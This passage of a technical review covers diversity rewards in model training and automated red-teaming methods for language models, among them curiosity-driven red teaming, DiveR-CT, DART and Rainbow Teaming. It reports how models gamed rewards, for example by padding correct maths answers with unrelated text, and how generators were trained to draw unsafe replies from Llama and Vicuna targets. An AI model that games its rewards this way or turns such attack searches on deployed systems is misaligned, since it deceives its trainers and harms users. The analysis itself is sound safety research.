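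The 6.4-point gain in the smaller model's win rate overstates the effect of the diversity reward, because leaving out the division alone accounts for 3.8 points, which leaves 2.6. Leaving it out also increased diversity, since Darling produced only 3.35 distinct answers with the division restored, but it doesn't explain the gain in diversity.

Multiplying the quality and diversity scores also did little better than adding them. The sum came within two points of the product on AlpacaEval and scored slightly higher on another benchmark's creative-writing prompts (69.2% against 68.8%). Li and colleagues had first put both scores on a common scale, which removed the main problem with adding them. Their results are good evidence for rewarding diversity of meaning, but only weak evidence for doing so by multiplying the scores.

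The diversity result also needs an independent check, because the reward's classifier was trained on the same human labels as NoveltyBench's classifier. A generator that exploited a mistake shared by the two classifiers would score well on both the reward and the benchmark.

The mathematics results don't have this problem, because a program checks the answers. Averaged over four competition benchmarks, Darling raised the 4-billion-parameter model's first-attempt accuracy from 23.4% to 26.9%, and its chance of getting at least one right answer in 128 attempts from 53.4% to 61.0%.

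### A capped bonus for correct answers

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, combined a gate with a cap. Their method, DIVER, trains models on mathematics problems with the reward

1 + λ·min(d, 0.65) for a correct answer, and 0 for a wrong one.

The weight λ starts at 0.1 and falls during training, so the bonus is never more than 0.065. One version of the method sets d to an answer's average difference in wording from the other answers to the same problem. Another sets d to the share of the answer's formulas that appear in none of the other answers, and a third uses both measures.

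| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Six mathematics benchmarks | Three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with a setting that favours exploration | 40.7 | 55.2 |
| Entropy-based exploration | 41.8 | 56.0 |
| Reward for at least one correct answer in a group | 41.5 | 55.3 |
| DIVER, wording | 42.3 | 58.4 |
| DIVER, formulas | 43.0 | 56.5 |
| DIVER, both | 43.1 | 58.8 |

The largest reported gain over the other methods was 6.7 percentage points, on a 2025 competition where each model had 32 attempts at every problem. The competition has 30 problems, so the gain is equivalent to solving two more.

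The best evidence for rewarding diversity only when the output is good comes from a test in which Hu and colleagues varied which answers could get the bonus. When they gave it to all answers, or only to wrong ones, the answers became much longer and accuracy fell sharply. A length penalty kept the answers short but didn't restore accuracy. Giving the bonus only to correct answers avoided both the extra length and the drop in accuracy. On difficult problems, it is much easier to produce diverse answers than correct ones, so a bonus for wrong answers lets the model get reward without learning to solve anything.

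In the same paper, Hu and colleagues tried different values of λ and found that even fairly large ones did only slight harm, but they did not vary the cap.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation may explain why λ mattered so little. Suppose all eight answers to a problem are correct, four with a diversity of 0.4 and four with 0.5. At λ = 0.1, the rewards are 1.04 and 1.05 and their standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are −1 and +1. They would be the same at λ = 0.01 or λ = 1. If half the answers in each set of four were wrong, the correct ones would have nearly equal advantages of 0.99 and 1.01. The rule therefore trains almost entirely for correctness on problems the model sometimes gets wrong, and entirely for diversity on problems it always gets right.

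Hu and colleagues also present a proof that their bonus leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged, but it doesn't apply to the bonus they used in DIVER. The proof requires the bonuses given during an answer to cancel out by the end, and in DIVER a bonus for the finished answer's diversity remains. Two equally correct answers would otherwise get the same reward, but this bonus gives the more unusual one a higher reward. Since the proof doesn't cover this case, designers should rely on the gate for protection.

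In DIVER's appendix, the GRPO baseline was more diverse than DIVER on all four measures, including two based on embeddings, but solved fewer problems with eight attempts (57.4% against 60.8%). The baseline's outputs became increasingly random late in training, so some of its variety was probably useless. DIVER's bonus seems to have helped by directing variety towards correct solutions.

### A pass mark set by the group

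When an image generator is rewarded only for including the requested words in a picture, it learns to produce legible words on noisy, blurred pictures. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, tried to prevent this over-optimisation in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a diffusion model, which makes a picture by removing noise step by step.

GARDO generates 24 pictures for each prompt and applies its diversity rule to the advantages:

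- if the advantage is positive, multiply it by the picture's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group
- if the advantage is negative, leave it alone.

The distances between images come from an image-embedding model. A good image gets almost no reward if the group contains a near-copy of it, and a bad image gets no extra reward for being unusual.

If A, B and C formed such a group, their average quality would be 0.683 and their advantages would be 0.267, 0.117 and −0.383. Multiplying by diversity changes A's advantage to 0.027 and B's to 0.058, so B scores highest. B also scores highest when C's quality rises to 0.45, the case in which the simple product failed.

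The printed formula shrinks nearly all the advantages of varied, high-quality pictures, although the paper describes this step as amplifying them. The original model's pictures are on average only about 0.22 apart, and the nearest neighbour is closer still. Unless the code rescales the distances, the positive advantages fall to about a fifth of their size or less, while the negative ones stay the same. Training then mainly discourages below-average pictures.

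The same paper applies a second gate, to the KL penalty. Two other reward models, one trained to judge attractiveness and one to predict human preferences, rank the pictures in each batch. The penalty applies to the roughly 10% of pictures whose rank on the rewarded score most exceeds their average rank from these two models. For example, a picture that beats 95% of the batch on legible text but only 20% and 30% on the other scores has an excess of 0.70. GARDO also replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the model being trained from time to time, so that an outdated reference doesn't hold training back.

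The table shows results on GenEval, a task that checks whether a picture contains the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. HPSv3 is a human preference model that was not used in training. Diversity is the average distance between pictures, multiplied by 100.

| Training, 2,000 steps | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| Quality only, no KL penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
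| Quality only, KL penalty on every picture | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the diversity rule | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

Adding the diversity rule raised diversity and the held-out preference score without lowering the rewarded score. Picture quality still didn't match that of the original model or the run with a full KL penalty. The diversity figure is less independent of the reward than HPSv3 is, since it appears to use the same embeddings as the reward.

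Between 600 and 1,400 steps on the text task, GARDO's text score rose from 0.92 to 0.96, while its HPSv3 score fell from 9.75 to 9.51 and its diversity from 21.60 to 21.03. These changes are small, but their direction is consistent with over-optimisation, so the gates may have slowed it without stopping it.

### A correct answer followed by padding

A quality gate does not stop outputs that pass the quality test and also game the diversity score. *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model learned to write such outputs.

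Their method, DQO, scores a group of answers to the same question by

(sum of the quality scores) + α·log det(L),

where L is a table of similarities between the answers' embeddings and det(L) is its determinant. For two answers with a similarity of s, the determinant is 1 − s², which is 1 for unrelated answers and 0 for identical ones. For larger groups it is close to zero whenever some of the answers nearly duplicate one another, so a few widely separated clusters score badly.

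Chen and colleagues tried this on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, with a quality score that checked only the final answer. The model learned to solve the problem and then keep writing. In one example, it correctly answered 110 coins in the required format, then began an unrelated multiple-choice question about powers of five. Irrelevant endings like this raised the diversity score, which covered the whole response, and didn't affect the quality score, because the final answer was still correct.

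The researchers then multiplied the diversity term by the cosine similarity between the question and the response, so that off-topic responses would earn less reward. This didn't stop the gaming either. When asked how many hours a man named Bobby spent on lunches and breaks, the model correctly answered 5, then invented and solved a second problem about how long Bobby walked his dog, which resembled the question but didn't help answer it.

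DQO adds its two scores without a gate, but a gate that checked only the final answer would still have let these padded responses through. Suppose a plain solution and a padded one are both correct, with diversity scores of 0.3 and 0.8. Multiplying correctness by diversity gives them rewards of 0.3 and 0.8, and DIVER's rule gives them 1.03 and 1.065, so the padded solution gets the higher reward under both.

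Li and colleagues rewarded unusual four-word sequences in mathematics, and the model also gamed that score, even though they multiplied it by correctness so that wrong answers got zero.

Chen and colleagues no longer saw padding in their own runs after they replaced the answer check with a reward model that scores the whole response, so that an irrelevant ending lowers the quality score. Whether this works depends on how heavily the reward model penalises padding and how the designer combines the scores. Suppose the plain solution scores 0.9 for quality and 0.3 for diversity, and the padded one scores 0.5 and 0.8. A quality gate at 0.7 excludes the padded solution, but multiplying the two scores gives 0.27 for the plain solution and 0.40 for the padded one, so the padded one still gets the higher reward. A reward model that scores long answers higher might even give the padded solution the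 higher quality score.

With the reward model in place, DQO did well without a gate. On GSM8K, its first-attempt accuracy was 76.3%, compared with 76.8% for quality-only training, and its chance of at least one correct answer in ten attempts was 91.2%, compared with 87.9%. Raising α from 1 to 5 improved DQO's scores to 77.7% and 93.3%. A gate therefore seems to matter less than having a quality score that covers all the text the diversity score covers.

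If only the answer can be checked, a program could discard everything after the first final answer before measuring diversity. That would have removed both endings described above, but a model could put its padding before the answer instead. Cutting text can also discard useful variety. When Hu and colleagues measured diversity over only the first 200, 500 or 1,000 tokens, performance was worse than with the full response.

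DQO also provides some evidence for limiting the diversity term. The logarithm of a determinant near zero is a large negative number, so the diversity term for a group with near-duplicates could outweigh the quality scores. Chen and colleagues therefore add a constant, normally 1, to the diagonal of L. For a group of four, the diversity term then varies by at most about 1.2 between identical and unrelated answers. With a constant of 0.1, it can vary by about 5.9.

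They tested this change on general instructions. With the constant at 0.1, the share of unique four-word sequences rose from 0.69 to 0.96, but the quality score fell from 6.56 to 3.44. A constant of 0.5 raised the share to 0.83 with no loss of quality (6.72). The range of the diversity term therefore matters a great deal, even at a fixed weight. A cap such as DIVER's limits that range differently, by withholding extra reward from the most diverse outputs.

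### What a gate costs

A gate gives the generator no incentive to try anything new while its outputs score below the pass mark. This is a serious drawback when successes are rare, as they often are early in a red-teaming run. A gate that required success would then give no diversity reward in most batches, just when novelty rewards may be most useful.

DIVER's results show the danger of rewarding diversity in failed outputs, but curiosity-driven red teaming shows that it can work, because it rewards novelty whether or not a prompt succeeds. One possible reason for the difference is length. DIVER let answers run to 8,192 tokens, so wrong answers had room to grow, whereas the prompts in the film-review test could add only ten tokens. A designer could start with a low quality threshold for the diversity reward and raise it as successes become more common, but none of these papers tests that.

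Multiplying quality by novelty still gives some reward for novelty early in a run, when a quality threshold might give none. A failed prompt with a quality of 0.02 gets a slightly higher reward if it is new than if it is a repeat, although the difference may be too small to guide training.

The level of the gate also matters. In the invented example, any gate above 0.30 and up to 0.80 admits B and excludes the original C. A gate of 0.85 also excludes B, so the generator goes back to repeating A. Near the gate, small classifier errors can change the reward sharply. With w = 1 and a gate at 0.7, an output with a diversity of 0.5 gets a reward of 0.69 if its quality is 0.69 and 1.21 if its quality is 0.71. If the classifier's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, an output with a true quality of 0.65 passes 31% of the time, and training will favour the kinds of output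 that the classifier overrates.

Phasing in the diversity reward would reduce this jump. If the reward rises steadily from zero at a quality of 0.6 to its full value at 0.8, the same two outputs score about 0.92 and 0.99. The disadvantage is that some outputs with quality below 0.7 receive part of the diversity reward.

A single pass mark may also suit some prompts and not others, since every answer may pass on an easy prompt and none on a hard one. *Forty Shades of Blue* uses a separate gate for each prompt, along with penalties. GARDO's gate also adapts to the prompt because it compares each picture with the group's average. But whenever the scores differ, some pictures pass a relative gate. Even if all 24 pictures are bad, those that score above average pass, and the most unusual of them get the most reward.

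A gate can also exclude good outputs, and unlike the problems above, this doesn't show up in the training scores. Quality classifiers are less reliable on unusual text, so a new and valuable output may get a low score and lose its diversity reward. The generator then produces fewer outputs like it. Designers can detect this by asking people to rate a sample of the high-diversity outputs that failed the gate. Tasks with checkable answers have less of this problem, because an unusual proof or calculation still passes if its final answer is right.

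### Effects on the safety of ordinary assistants

None of the four papers reports whether its diversity reward changed the toxicity or safety of the model's outputs. Their main experiments measure correctness, preference, image quality and diversity. This gap matters to anyone training an assistant, particularly with a method like Darling, which trains on real users' requests.

Darling's reward can favour a harmful answer over a refusal, because refusals tend to resemble one another. Suppose an assistant answers a harmful request eight times, refusing seven times and complying once. Under Darling's measure, each refusal differs in meaning from only one of the other seven answers, so its diversity is 1/7. The harmful answer differs from all of them and scores 1. If the quality scores are 0.9 for a refusal and 0.3 for the harmful answer, multiplying quality by diversity gives 0.13 for each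 refusal and 0.30 for the harmful answer, so training favours the harmful answer.

With a gate at 0.7, the harmful answer would get no diversity reward and the refusals would score higher, provided that the quality score reflects the harm. The designer could also drop the diversity reward for requests that the assistant should refuse. These numbers are invented and don't show that any of the trained models became less safe, but the example is a reason to run the same safety tests on the assistant before and after diversity training.

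## Keeping outputs readable and on topic

In red teaming, the quality score depends only on the target's reply, so a gibberish prompt that happens to draw an offensive answer passes every quality floor or gate described so far and earns the full diversity reward. The designer therefore needs a separate check on the prompt itself.

That check has to cover three requirements. A prompt is fluent if its words and grammar look like ordinary language, meaningful if a reader can understand the request, and relevant if it fits the use being tested. The invented prompts below are for testing an assistant on a bicycle shop's website.

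| Prompt | Fluent | Meaningful | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I return a helmet that doesn't fit? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| helmet to small how i send back | No | Yes | Yes |
| How do I return a helmet to its previous Thursday? | Yes | No | In topic only |
| Which river runs through Vienna? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Refund pedal the helmet of because pump | No | No | In topic only |

A customer might well send the second prompt, although a strict fluency filter would reject it. The third could pass that filter, but a developer would learn little from the reply.

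### The KL penalty and perplexity

Hong and colleagues describe the KL penalty as a common way to avoid gibberish, but it only measures how much the generator differs from the reference model and doesn't measure whether either model's text is well written.

In the earlier calculation, a generator that picked ten tokens at random had a KL divergence of about 30. A generator that always writes the same ten-token question has the same divergence if the reference model gives each token of the question a probability of 1/20. The penalty can therefore be the same for a collapsed generator that writes good English and one that produces different gibberish every time.

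Perplexity separates these two cases. It measures how surprising a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n)·Σ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the i-th of the text's n tokens. The question has a perplexity of 20, while a string of tokens that each have a probability of one in a million has a perplexity of 1,000,000. A designer can reject any output above a chosen limit, or subtract a penalty that grows with perplexity.

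Because perplexity is an average, a fragment of nonsense can go unnoticed in otherwise fluent text. The perplexity is 59 if one token in ten is nonsense, but only 26 if it is one in forty, which is barely above that of clean text. Repetition lowers perplexity. If a generator writes the ten-token question four times in a row, and the model gives each token of the last three copies a probability of 0.9, the perplexity falls from 20 to about 2.3.

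Perplexity also rises for good text containing words that are rare in the model's training data, such as technical terms, unusual names and regional spellings. It is a poor test of whether text makes sense, since an absurd sentence may contain only one or two surprising words, and it doesn't measure relevance.

### Restricting what training can change

Another approach is to limit how much of the generator can change, for example with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A 768-by-768 weight matrix, which matches the width of the smallest GPT-2, holds 589,824 numbers. LoRA can adjust it by adding the product of two smaller matrices, one 768 by 8 and the other 8 by 768, which together hold 12,288 numbers, or about 2% as many. Training so few numbers is meant to preserve most of the generator's language ability.

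Zheng and colleagues tested LoRA and the KL penalty on the film-review task, with 50,000 prompts per run and three random seeds per setting. Removing the KL penalty from curiosity-driven red teaming hardly changed its score, while removing both lowered it sharply. They show the scores only in charts, so the exact size of the drop is unclear.

The first result is unsurprising, because the KL penalty had a weight of only 0.001.

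The second result is weak evidence about readability. The score combines toxicity with novelty and counts only prompts below a gibberish limit, so more gibberish, fewer toxic replies or less variety could each have lowered it. The comparison may also have been between two ways of limiting how much the generator changes. Zheng and colleagues say they either used LoRA or trained only the generator's last two blocks, so the runs without LoRA may still have left most of the model frozen.

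Freezing most of a model doesn't prevent collapse. *DiveR-CT* trains only two of the generator's layers, yet its quality-only runs still converged on a handful of prompts. LoRA limits how many values training can adjust, but adjusting a few can change the output a great deal.

### Gibberish classifiers

A gibberish classifier judges the text directly. *DiveR-CT* uses one with four classes:

- noise, such as random characters
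- word salad, meaning real words in no sensible order
- mild gibberish, such as a sentence with faulty grammar or sense
- clean text.

The training uses only the probability of clean text, so it can treat a minor grammatical error much like a string of random characters.

Zheng and colleagues weighted the gibberish penalty the same as toxicity in their version of curiosity-driven red teaming. The table shows the most extreme cases, with each of the two novelty terms ranging from 0 to 1.

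| Prompt | Toxicity | Novelty | Gibberish penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, clean and successful | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| New, noise and successful | 1 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| New, noise and unsuccessful | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Repeated, clean and successful | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The penalty works as long as the generator can keep finding new, clean prompts that succeed. Once it runs out of them, noisy prompts get at least as much reward as repeated ones. Real novelty scores rarely cover the whole range, so the incentive to add noise is usually weaker than this.

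*DiveR-CT* replaces the penalty with a constraint, for the same reason that it sets a minimum for toxicity. The paper compares this constraint with an ordinary gibberish reward, keeping the toxicity minimum at 0.7. The table gives averages and standard errors over three runs.

| Gibberish control | Attack success rate | 1 − Self-BLEU | Word-sequence Vendi | Mean semantic distance | Semantic Vendi |
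|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | 68.6% ± 0.5 | 0.834 ± 0.024 | 0.964 ± 0.014 | 0.391 ± 0.022 | 0.123 ± 0.012 |
| Reward | 68.1% ± 2.1 | 0.811 ± 0.014 | 0.961 ± 0.026 | 0.385 ± 0.024 | 0.120 ± 0.015 |

The constraint does slightly better on every measure, but each gap is smaller than its standard error, so the runs don't show a real advantage. The comparison also omits the most relevant result, how much gibberish each version produced.

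### A threshold that needs checking

*DiveR-CT* defines the gibberish cost as the negative of the probability that a prompt is clean, and requires the average cost to stay at or below 0.1. This cost is never above zero, so even pure noise would satisfy the constraint. Anyone who wants to reuse the constraint should first check its sign.

The scoring method is named "not_clean" in the paper's settings, which suggests that the program used the probability that text is unclean, 1 − p(clean). A limit of 0.1 then makes sense, because it requires the average probability of clean text to be at least 0.9. Zheng and colleagues read the method this way in their own version, which uses a gibberish score with a limit of 0.1.

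The paper also reports that the multiplier on the gibberish constraint rose and fell in small waves during training, which supports this reading. A multiplier rises only when prompts break the constraint. Under the printed definition they never could, so the multiplier could only have fallen. With 90% of the probability on clean text, it would have dropped from 1 to about 0.05 within a hundred updates. A misprint is therefore more likely than a constraint that did nothing, though only the program's code can confirm this. A designer who keeps the printed definition of the cost should set the limit to −0.9.

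Even the corrected constraint applies only to the average, so one prompt in ten can be pure noise if the rest are perfectly clean.

### What the published samples look like

The samples printed in *DiveR-CT* show that unnatural prompts can remain after gibberish control. Several prompts from its curiosity-driven runs join ordinary words with hyphens or run them together into long pseudo-words. Some measures of word novelty would count each new combination as a new word, so the novelty reward may have encouraged these combinations. Prompts from the constrained method are mostly complete sentences, but many put unrelated people, animals and objects into scenes that no ordinary user would ask about.

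These samples show that a developer has to read the prompts, because a set of prompts can have a good average gibberish score and still include many odd ones. The samples don't prove that the generator fooled the gibberish classifier, since the tables give a toxicity score for each reply but no gibberish score for the prompt, and neither method required every prompt to pass.

Readable prompts can be just as uninformative. Hong and colleagues tested Llama-2-7b-chat and found 196 prompts whose replies the classifier marked as toxic. The four examples in the main text are all fluent, so a fluency filter would have kept them. Some are questions about personal experiences the chatbot can't have had. The chatbot replies by politely correcting the question, sometimes wrongly, and in one reply it denies that college football is a real activity. The classifier gave these replies toxicity probabilities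 of 51% to 94%, though most readers would probably find them unhelpful rather than toxic.

### Comparing prompts with examples

Checking relevance requires some description of the intended use. The designer can supply a topic, a set of example prompts, or a separate reference prompt for each output.

*DiveR-CT* measured how closely generated prompts matched the wording of an existing collection of red-teaming prompts, though it didn't reward the match. At attack success rates of about 69%, its own constrained method scored 0.070 (standard error 0.001) on BLEU, a measure of word overlap, and the curiosity-driven method scored 0.040 (standard error 0.003). The constrained method therefore stayed closer to the collection's wording, but both had moved well away from it compared with the untrained generator, which scored 0.170. A low score is a useful warning of drift, but a relevant prompt with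 original wording would also score low.

Nöther, Singla and Radanović (2025), in *Text-Diffusion Red-Teaming of Large Language Models*, keep the search relevant by giving the generator a reference prompt and having it produce a variant that draws a more harmful reply. A constraint limits how far the variant may move from the reference prompt, with the limit set by a budget ε.

Their method, DART, borrows ideas from diffusion models but makes its change in a single step:

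1. An embedding model turns the reference prompt into a vector.
2. The generator proposes a second vector, the "noise", and the program subtracts it from the first.
3. A decoder turns the result back into text.
4. The target answers, and a classifier scores the answer for toxicity.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the generator to raise the toxicity score. Training adds a penalty of

β·max(0, length of the noise vector − ε),

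so changes within the budget cost nothing. Here β is the weight of this penalty and has nothing to do with KL divergence.

Nöther and colleagues compared DART with an ordinary generator that writes its variant of a reference prompt one token at a time. That generator received a reward of −10 whenever the cosine similarity between its variant and the reference fell below a set minimum. With a minimum of 0.5 and GPT2-alpaca as the target, its variants of prompts from a human red-teaming dataset succeeded 1.3% of the time, compared with 2.3% for the unmodified prompts. The researchers consider such a generator a poor fit for the task because it has to rebuild the whole prompt to make a small change.

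Another test replaced the similarity rule with a KL penalty alone. Similarity fell to 0.15, far below the required 0.5, so the penalty didn't keep the variants on topic. Drifting off topic brought almost no benefit in this test, as the average toxicity reward hardly changed (−8.60 against −8.63).

### What closeness costs

An extended version of *Text-Diffusion Red-Teaming of Large Language Models* (2025) gives results for three budgets. Human raters reviewed up to 100 successful prompts per setting and judged whether the target's reply was still related to the reference prompt. The table covers the human red-teaming dataset, and its last column multiplies the success rate by the share of replies that raters judged related.

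| Target | Budget ε | Attack success rate | Cosine similarity | Judged related | Related successes per 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-alpaca | No change | 2.3% | 1.00 | 100% | 2.3 |
| GPT2-alpaca | 0.1 | 3.8% | 0.87 | 92% | 3.5 |
| GPT2-alpaca | 0.5 | 15.4% | 0.73 | 83% | 12.8 |
| GPT2-alpaca | 2 | 42.0% | 0.53 | 64% | 26.9 |
| Vicuna-7b | No change | 1.6% | 1.00 | 100% | 1.6 |
| Vicuna-7b | 0.1 | 2.5% | 0.86 | 98% | 2.4 |
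| Vicuna-7b | 0.5 | 3.9% | 0.74 | 82% | 3.2 |
| Vicuna-7b | 2 | 43.2% | 0.48 | 53% | 22.9 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | No change | 0.2% | 1.00 | 100% | 0.2 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.1 | 0.8% | 0.89 | 100% | 0.8 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.5 | 1.1% | 0.73 | 84% | 0.9 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 2 | 3.4% | 0.43 | 39% | 1.3 |

With a larger budget, the search finds more failures, but a smaller share of them are on topic. The number of on-topic failures still rises with the budget for every target. For Vicuna-7b, it rises about sevenfold when the budget goes from 0.5 to 2. If the ratings are right, a designer could search with a loose budget and discard the off-topic results afterwards, but would have to rate far more prompts.

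The ratings are probably too high, though. Raters compared the reply with the original prompt, which doesn't show that the new prompt asks for the same thing. In the published samples at the loosest budget, the variants keep a theme or a few words from the original but often change the request entirely or make little sense. The loose budget might have much less of an advantage under a stricter rating.

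The search also worked when it started from harmless prompts. Unmodified ordinary instructions drew no toxic replies from GPT2-alpaca or Vicuna-7b, but variants within a budget of 0.5 drew them 8.0% and 3.1% of the time, respectively. The ratings for these instructions are identical at budgets of 0.5 and 2 for all three targets, which looks like a copying error, so they don't reliably show how many variants stayed on topic.

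These experiments measure success and closeness but not the diversity of the faults found. The method must still reduce coverage, because a search near the reference prompts can't reach faults far from all of them. If a bicycle shop's reference set covers only returns and repairs, the search will probably miss a fault in how the assistant discusses accidents.

In exchange, the designer knows which topics the search covered. Nöther and colleagues used this to test Vicuna-7b on prompts grouped by type of harm. With a budget of 0.5, DART rarely succeeded on most topics involving violence, privacy or illegal instructions, and succeeded more often on controversial and adult topics. A developer can use these results to decide where to start repairs. A low success rate is weaker evidence of safety, because the search may have missed a harmful variant.

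### When broken text should count

Keeping a prompt close to a sensible one doesn't guarantee that it will be readable. Nöther and colleagues report that most of the prompts they found contain small errors, such as typos, faulty grammar or unrelated words. They argue that a model's safeguards should withstand such errors, but concede that correct sentences might make the failures easier to interpret.

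A good objection to strict readability filters is that real users mistype, write in a second language and leave sentences unfinished. A filter that accepts only clean prose would hide faults that these people might encounter, leaving the assistant less thoroughly tested for them than for users who write well. But the objection applies only to errors that people make. A customer may misspell "helmet" or leave out a verb, but is unlikely to send a dozen words joined by hyphens.

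Real user messages are therefore the best standard for a test of ordinary use. Nöther and colleagues suggest that reference prompts can come from user data, so a bicycle shop could start the search from real customer messages, with their errors left in. Raters who know those messages could then judge whether a customer might send each variant. Neither DiveR-CT nor DART compares its prompts with real users' messages, so their results don't show how many of the failures would occur in ordinary use.

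A test meant to cover every possible input should keep unreadable prompts. An attacker can send any string, so an unreadable prompt that draws a harmful reply reveals a fault in the model, and filtering it out would make the model look safer than it is. *DiveR-CT* treats this kind of testing as a separate task, distinguishing red teaming from adversarial attacks, which often use illegible sequences of tokens.

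The extended version of *Text-Diffusion Red-Teaming of Large Language Models* notes that researchers have proposed perplexity filters as a defence against hostile prompts. If the deployed system has such a filter, the test should include it, because a prompt that the filter blocks never reaches the model.

A developer who cares about both kinds of use can run two searches and count their results separately. In a combined search, gibberish could make up most of the prompts because it is easy to produce, and it gives the developer little idea of which topic needs repair. With a combined count, thousands of unreadable successes could also hide that the search found only a few faults that customers could encounter.

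## Getting variety from the design of the search

The methods described so far put a diversity score into the reward, and training then maximises that score. Developers can also change how the search works, so that repeating one good output is no longer the best strategy. These designs rely less on a novelty bonus, but each still has a rule for telling outputs apart, and a generator can exploit that rule.

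### Novelty search with a minimum requirement

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley described novelty search, a form of evolutionary search, in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011). An evolutionary search keeps a population of candidate solutions, makes altered copies of some and discards others, usually keeping those closest to the goal. Novelty search ignores the goal and keeps the candidates whose behaviour differs most from that of their nearest neighbours, past and present. The idea is that getting closer to a goal doesn't always help to reach it. For example, a robot that always moves nearer to the exit of a maze can get stuck in a dead end, while one that keeps reaching new places may find the way round.

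*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) traces the novelty rewards of curiosity-driven red teaming to novelty search. But novelty search compares what candidates do, such as where a robot ends up, whereas curiosity-driven red teaming compares how prompts are written. The closest equivalent of the robot's position would be the fault a prompt exposes, which is much harder to measure.

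With text, a search for novelty alone would soon fill up with gibberish. Lehman and Stanley's minimal-criteria version discards every candidate that fails a basic requirement and rewards novelty among the rest. Of the three invented prompts used earlier, A is repeated but effective (q = 0.95, d = 0.1), B is new and effective (q = 0.80, d = 0.5), and C is new gibberish (q = 0.30, d = 1.0). If the requirement is a quality of at least 0.7, A gets a reward of 0.1, B gets 0.5 and C gets nothing. Unlike the gate described earlier, this rule gives no extra reward for quality above the threshold, so the search does not favour a quality of 0.95 over one of 0.71.

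The rule also gives the search no guidance until some candidate passes the quality test. If only one prompt in a thousand succeeds, the designer may have to start from prompts that already work. Even then, the search can still exploit mistakes in the quality test or the measure of behaviour.

### Keeping the best output in each category

A quality-diversity archive replaces the distance measure with named categories. The designer draws up a grid whose cells stand for different kinds of output, and the program keeps the best output it has found for each cell. The best-known version is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015.

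Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, applied it to red teaming with a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles. One round of the search goes as follows:

1. The program picks a stored prompt at random and a different cell to fill.
2. A language model rewrites the prompt twice, first to fit the new cell's risk category and then to fit its attack style.
3. The program discards the result if its wording is too close to the original's.
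4. The target model answers the new prompt.
5. Another language model compares this answer with the one drawn by the prompt already in the cell, and the program keeps the prompt that drew the more unsafe answer.

This process doesn't train the generator. Each prompt competes only with the one in its own cell, so a very effective prompt can't displace prompts in other cells. A weak prompt can also survive if the search finds nothing better for its cell, so a full grid can still contain prompts that fail.

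The program is supposed to choose weak cells more often, but the printed formula makes the probability of choosing a cell proportional to exp(F/t), where F is the cell's current score and t is a temperature. With a positive t this favours strong cells, so the formula needs a minus sign in front of F.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the stored prompts succeeded against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, with GPT-4 as the judge, and 98% succeeded against two less resistant models. These rates cover only the prompts the search kept, so they aren't comparable with those in earlier sections, which count everything a generator wrote. Samvelyan and colleagues also tried writing each prompt from scratch and rewriting prompts only within their own cells. Both versions did worse, which supports the idea that a prompt for one category is a useful starting point for another.

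### What the categories leave open

The categories overlap, so one prompt can fit several cells with hardly any change. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the word-overlap check in step 3, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but Self-BLEU rose from 0.42 to 0.79 (on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower means more varied). The search had reused its most effective prompts across the grid. Much of the variety in wording therefore came from this check, which has the same weaknesses as other word-overlap measures. It also compares a prompt only with its parent, so it can miss a near-copy elsewhere in the archive.

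The search can also reward mislabelled prompts. The program stores each prompt under the category it requested, without checking that the prompt fits. Samvelyan and colleagues chose this partly because a classifier might assign prompts to the wrong cells. However, step 5 compares only how unsafe the answers are, so a prompt that drifts into an easier category can beat one that fits the requested one.

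Some evidence suggests that this didn't happen often for the risk categories. A second judge, Llama Guard, counted a success only if the answer broke the rule for its assigned category, and it still gave a success rate of 95% on Llama 2-chat 7B. The researchers report no similar check on attack styles. In a separate test on cybersecurity prompts, an automatic judge marked every stored prompt as successful, while human experts accepted between 80% and 94%, depending on the target. The quality score can therefore be wrong even for correctly labelled prompts.

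Variety is also limited to the categories someone thought of in advance. Samvelyan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-chat 7B to refuse prompts from 12 archives and tested it on three archives they had held back. The prompts' success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. When they ran the search again on the fine-tuned model, it still reached 39%, even though it used the same categories. The held-back prompts had made the repair look far more complete than it was.

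*RainbowPlus* (2025), a successor, criticises the limit of one prompt per cell. It also calls pairwise comparisons inefficient and says they make poor use of the scores. Samvelyan and colleagues had chosen comparisons because language models agree with people more closely when they compare two answers than when they grade one. Comparisons can also still pick out a better prompt once a numerical score has reached its maximum.

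### Successors to Rainbow Teaming

Wang and colleagues train several specialised generators on examples from an archive of good prompts, dividing a grid of 14 risk categories and various attack styles between them. They assign a generator a category and a style, then reward it for matching both and for drawing an unsafe reply. They report 27.6% better coverage of the grid than earlier methods, including one that samples in proportion to reward. The comparison favours their method because it scores every generator on categories that only theirs was trained to cover. Rewarding a generator for matching a category can also train it to produce prompts that the category judge mislabels. Rainbow Teaming's rewriter was not trained, so it was not under this pressure.

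Cells can still help developers fix vulnerabilities. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) searches over named strategies instead of raw text. This makes the search space smaller, but lets developers sort the results by strategy.

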